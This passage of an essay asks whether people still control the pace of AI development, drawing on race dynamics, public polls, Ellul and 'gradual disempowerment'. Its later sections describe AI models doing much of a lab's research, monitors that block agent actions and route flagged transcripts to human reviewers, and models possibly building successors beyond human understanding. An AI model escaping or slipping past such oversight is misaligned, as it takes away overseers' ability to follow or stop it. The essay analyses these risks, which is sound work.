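Another commenter on the same post explained why a worried company might keep racing. Suppose its leaders think that AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. By their own estimate, stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The rival's leaders may believe the same about their own company. Both companies will then keep racing for the sake of safety, although at least one is wrong about which of them is safer.

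This is a small version of the mechanism Allan Dafoe described, in which competition turns separate decisions into a course that nobody chose. It suggests that an agreement would do more than one company pausing alone. However, Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. China is another obstacle, since he estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than that lead, and so would probably require an international agreement.

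Investment gives the race some of the momentum that Thomas Hughes found in electric power. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate Project, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Investors will want customers for that computing power, which gives the companies a reason to use their data centres, but not necessarily to train ever more capable models. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, the companies would use the data centres to serve more customers.

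In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast. The poll is good evidence that the public does not set the pace, but it doesn't show that nobody does. It also doesn't measure how much people would give up for slower progress, or whether the issue would change their vote.

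Congress could turn that opinion into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. One would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. By comparison, Anthropic estimates that Claude's share of the company's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

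Governments and companies have nevertheless intervened. According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. But keeping a model from the public does not slow research much if the company's own researchers can still use it.

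Few people make the decisions, too. On the day Amodei published his September essay, Parekh writes, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed the idea in public. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Winner's idea of drift fits this case poorly because, unlike the reindeer herders with their snowmobiles, the leaders of the AI race are few and have described the danger themselves. They keep racing mostly because they distrust one another and China, and because of the money at stake.

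The failure of the 2023 letter is weaker evidence than it may seem that people cannot control the race. Amodei says that a pause "made little sense back then", because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If the people in charge ignored the letter because they disagreed with it, they were exercising control, whether or not they were right. However, Amodei gave this explanation in hindsight, and his company gained by continuing. The years after 2026 will be a better test, because several of the same people now say they want to slow down.

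### Essays and job applications written for machines

Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for changing aims to suit the available means. It is easiest to find outside the laboratories. Programs that try to detect AI-written essays can have much the same effect as the computer-marked college tests he described.

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors wrongly classified about 61% of the essays as AI-generated. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to about 12%. A student who had written her own essay could therefore have made it less likely to be flagged by having ChatGPT revise it. The experiment shows that students had a reason to tailor their writing to detectors, but it did not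 measure how many did.

Teachers can also refuse to adapt. Vanderbilt University switched off its AI-writing detector in August 2023. It had submitted 75,000 papers to the supplier's checking service the year before, and calculated that even the supplier's claimed error rate of 1% would have meant about 750 false accusations.

Hiring may be harder to change, because applicants and employers react to each other. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang found that language models tend to favour résumés that they wrote themselves. In a simulation of hiring in 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Applicants who learn this have a reason to let a model write for them, and employers who then receive many more polished applications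 have a reason to let a model read them. Employers may end up choosing applicants who used the right model over better candidates. The researchers also found that simple changes could cut the bias by more than half, so an employer who knows about the problem can reduce it.

A company can also make using AI an aim in itself. In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees that their performance reviews would include questions about their use of AI. Teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI could not do the work. The reviews reward a useful skill if AI makes employees more productive, but they lead to reverse adaptation if employees start using AI on tasks where it doesn't help because they will be asked about it.

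### Out of control, normal or slipping away

Heystee argued in 2023 that people who fear a future AI getting out of control overlook that technology as a whole is already out of control. Heystee means that technology runs counter to human purposes and that there is no obvious way to bring it back under them, since there is no single machine to switch off. People developed image recognition and language processing because earlier technology had produced more data than they could handle, and each solution creates problems that call for further technology. Heystee expected calls for a pause to be ignored and people's power to direct AI to be "marginal at best".

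This has held up fairly well as a forecast, since for three years nobody paused and the eventual delay gained perhaps three days. The explanation is less convincing. Amodei's main reasons for not stopping are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. The first is a political problem that an agreement might solve. Anthropic also accepted a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety, which is hard to reconcile with the view that efficiency alone determines what happens. A follower of Ellul could reply that safety research is one more technique for solving problems that technique created. But if both racing ahead and holding back count as technique, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory. Heystee does grant in a footnote that if enough individuals resisted, they could change a society's direction.

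The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think people can and should remain in control of AI, and they reject technological determinism. They treat inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them as separate steps, and argue that the last is slow. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis must likewise test it, train its staff and satisfy regulators. These delays give institutions time to set terms for how AI is used.

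That argument is weaker for AI laboratories than for hospitals. When a company uses its own model for research, it is both developer and customer, no regulator has to approve each use, and a failed experiment usually harms nobody. One would therefore expect AI laboratories to adopt AI fastest, and Anthropic's figures are consistent with that. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about most of the economy even if AI research speeds up.

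Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower way of losing control in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, institutions will have less reason to care what people want, even if no AI system rebels. For instance, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies depends less on a prosperous and cooperative workforce. Kulveit and colleagues worry that society will stop needing people, rather than train them to fit its methods as Ellul feared.

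The 1,386 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* illustrate how this could happen. Their employers have to take them seriously, in part because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace. If models did nearly all the research, the same petition might carry much less weight. But people can have power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many countries court them because they vote. It is uncertain whether votes and property rights would still protect people if hardly anyone's work were needed, and no society has been in that position.

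### Who gains from calling it inevitable

Both radicals and executives often describe AI as a force that arrives from outside society. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) gives the example of the American senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the rich to soften AI's effects but treats its arrival as given. The article argues that people who talk this way hope at best for "guardrails" and do not ask who should design the technology itself.

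In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf answers that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and that emerging technologies tend to develop where the money is. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when it asked everyone to slow down. Limiting the pace of development at all companies might even help the leader stay ahead. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it does not refute Amodei's warning. Amodei has also asked for outside inspectors and for laws that would let the government block his own company's models.

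In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the coming transition "turbulent and inevitable", though he also described the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling. By November he was calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Most of the reasons he then gives are reasons for not wanting to stop, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. He is therefore defending a choice, at least for his own company.

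Belief in a race can also help to start one. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb was possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The American bomb programme followed, but as Technology and Society notes, Germany never mounted a sustained effort. The comparison with AI is imperfect because Chinese companies really are building advanced models. But people can only guess how China would respond if American companies slowed down, and those who call a slowdown hopeless have not tested that claim.

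### When AI does the research

Ellul described self-augmentation as a process in which one advance leads to the next and human intervention "appears only as an incidental cause". This was an exaggeration in 1954, because people still had to make every advance. At the AI companies, models now do part of the work.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a way to estimate how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the method begins with about 15,000 research and development tasks sampled from the company's records for July 2026. Anthropic grouped these into a tree of categories, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and models did each kind of work, and separate copies of Claude rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement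 to full autonomy. By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work measured was fully autonomous.

Having a model rate the work of similar models is an obvious weakness. A share of tasks is also different from a share of progress, because one good decision about what to study may matter more than a hundred well-run experiments.

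METR looked at the rate of progress instead. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

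These two figures give a rough estimate of how much AI progress now depends on AI itself. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, progress without AI's contribution would run at 1.2, so about 40% of the current pace depends on it. This assumes that the causes simply add up, and both inputs are very uncertain. Competition also keeps the public from checking them, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers go faster.

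Self-augmentation thus now partly describes machines. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei describes the extreme case as models that build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He says that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. Even then, the process would not govern itself in Kant's sense if it only pursued better scores on measures that people had chosen. It would resemble AlphaZero, which could not assess whether winning mattered. People would still have set the goal, but they might no longer be able to follow or stop what the models did to reach it.

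### The decisions people still make

People at Anthropic still decide how much computing power research gets, when to start a large training run, which results count as improvement and whether to release a model. The delay in November was one such decision. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to make these decisions more systematic. Companies would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss alone would be an inadequate limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore make a model more capable without lowering its loss.

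Supervising the research is harder than deciding when to begin it. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. The most urgent of these, roughly 50 or one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer. People decided what the monitors should look for, but on most days software determines what a person sees.

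Judging the results can also be difficult. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two disagreed about the threshold even though METR had seen a private version of the report and a great deal of other internal data.

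A waiting period before a new model helps to build the next one would help only if people used it to find out what the model can do and whether they can trust its work. Anthropic's managers can postpone a training run without understanding how Claude did the research behind it. But to decide when it is safe to go ahead, they need to understand that research or have a good reason to trust whoever checked it.
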